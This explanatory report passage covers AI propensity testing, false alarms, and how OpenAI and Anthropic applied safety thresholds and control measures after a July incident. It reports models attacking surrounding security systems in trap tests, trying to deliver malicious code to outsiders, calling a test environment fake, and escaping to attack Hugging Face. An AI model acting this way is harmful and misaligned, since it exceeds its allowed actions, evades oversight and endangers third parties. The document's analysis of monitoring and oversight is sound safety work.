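Tests of propensity can give different results even for the same model. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build traps in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra, by then called GPT-6 Astra, tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 32% of runs. The two tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave, and Astra often said that the institute's environment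 was fake. A company with only the first result could be far too confident in the model.

Alarms that come too early cause a different problem. Suppose a company tests 21 models over several years, and only one can escape. A cautious test catches that one but also flags a quarter of the other 20, so five of the six alarms are false. If each alarm stops training for a month, staff will soon look for reasons to ignore the next one.

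A company can avoid some of this by starting with a limited response. After any alarm, it can close outbound connections and watch the model more closely, and stop training only after a second, harder test. It can also take precautions before any alarm. In December 2025, OpenAI said that it was planning as though new models could pose a "High" risk. This protects against a test that misses something, but once every new model gets the same label, the label no longer helps staff pick out the one that needs special care.

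### What companies did after the July attack

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest case so far of a company applying its own threshold. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

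OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule the ability out. If it had waited for proof, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under weaker controls. But OpenAI made every judgement itself, including the judgement that its new safeguards were good enough for release.

The response took substantial computing power and delayed projects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI also changed its networks so that a single compromised service should no longer be enough for an agent to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many projects involving Astra or hacking stayed paused until they could meet the new standard. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days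 after announcing that it was on hold.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in principle, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This would move the decision earlier. Most thresholds were designed to control release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the rules.

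OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI was slow to notice the July escape, so being able to stop a model quickly will help only if the monitors work.

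It is less clear who at OpenAI now monitors the thresholds. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

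Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it looks more like a judgement by management than the automatic result of a failed test. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that delaying the training run would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix weaknesses in the systems that will have to contain the model.
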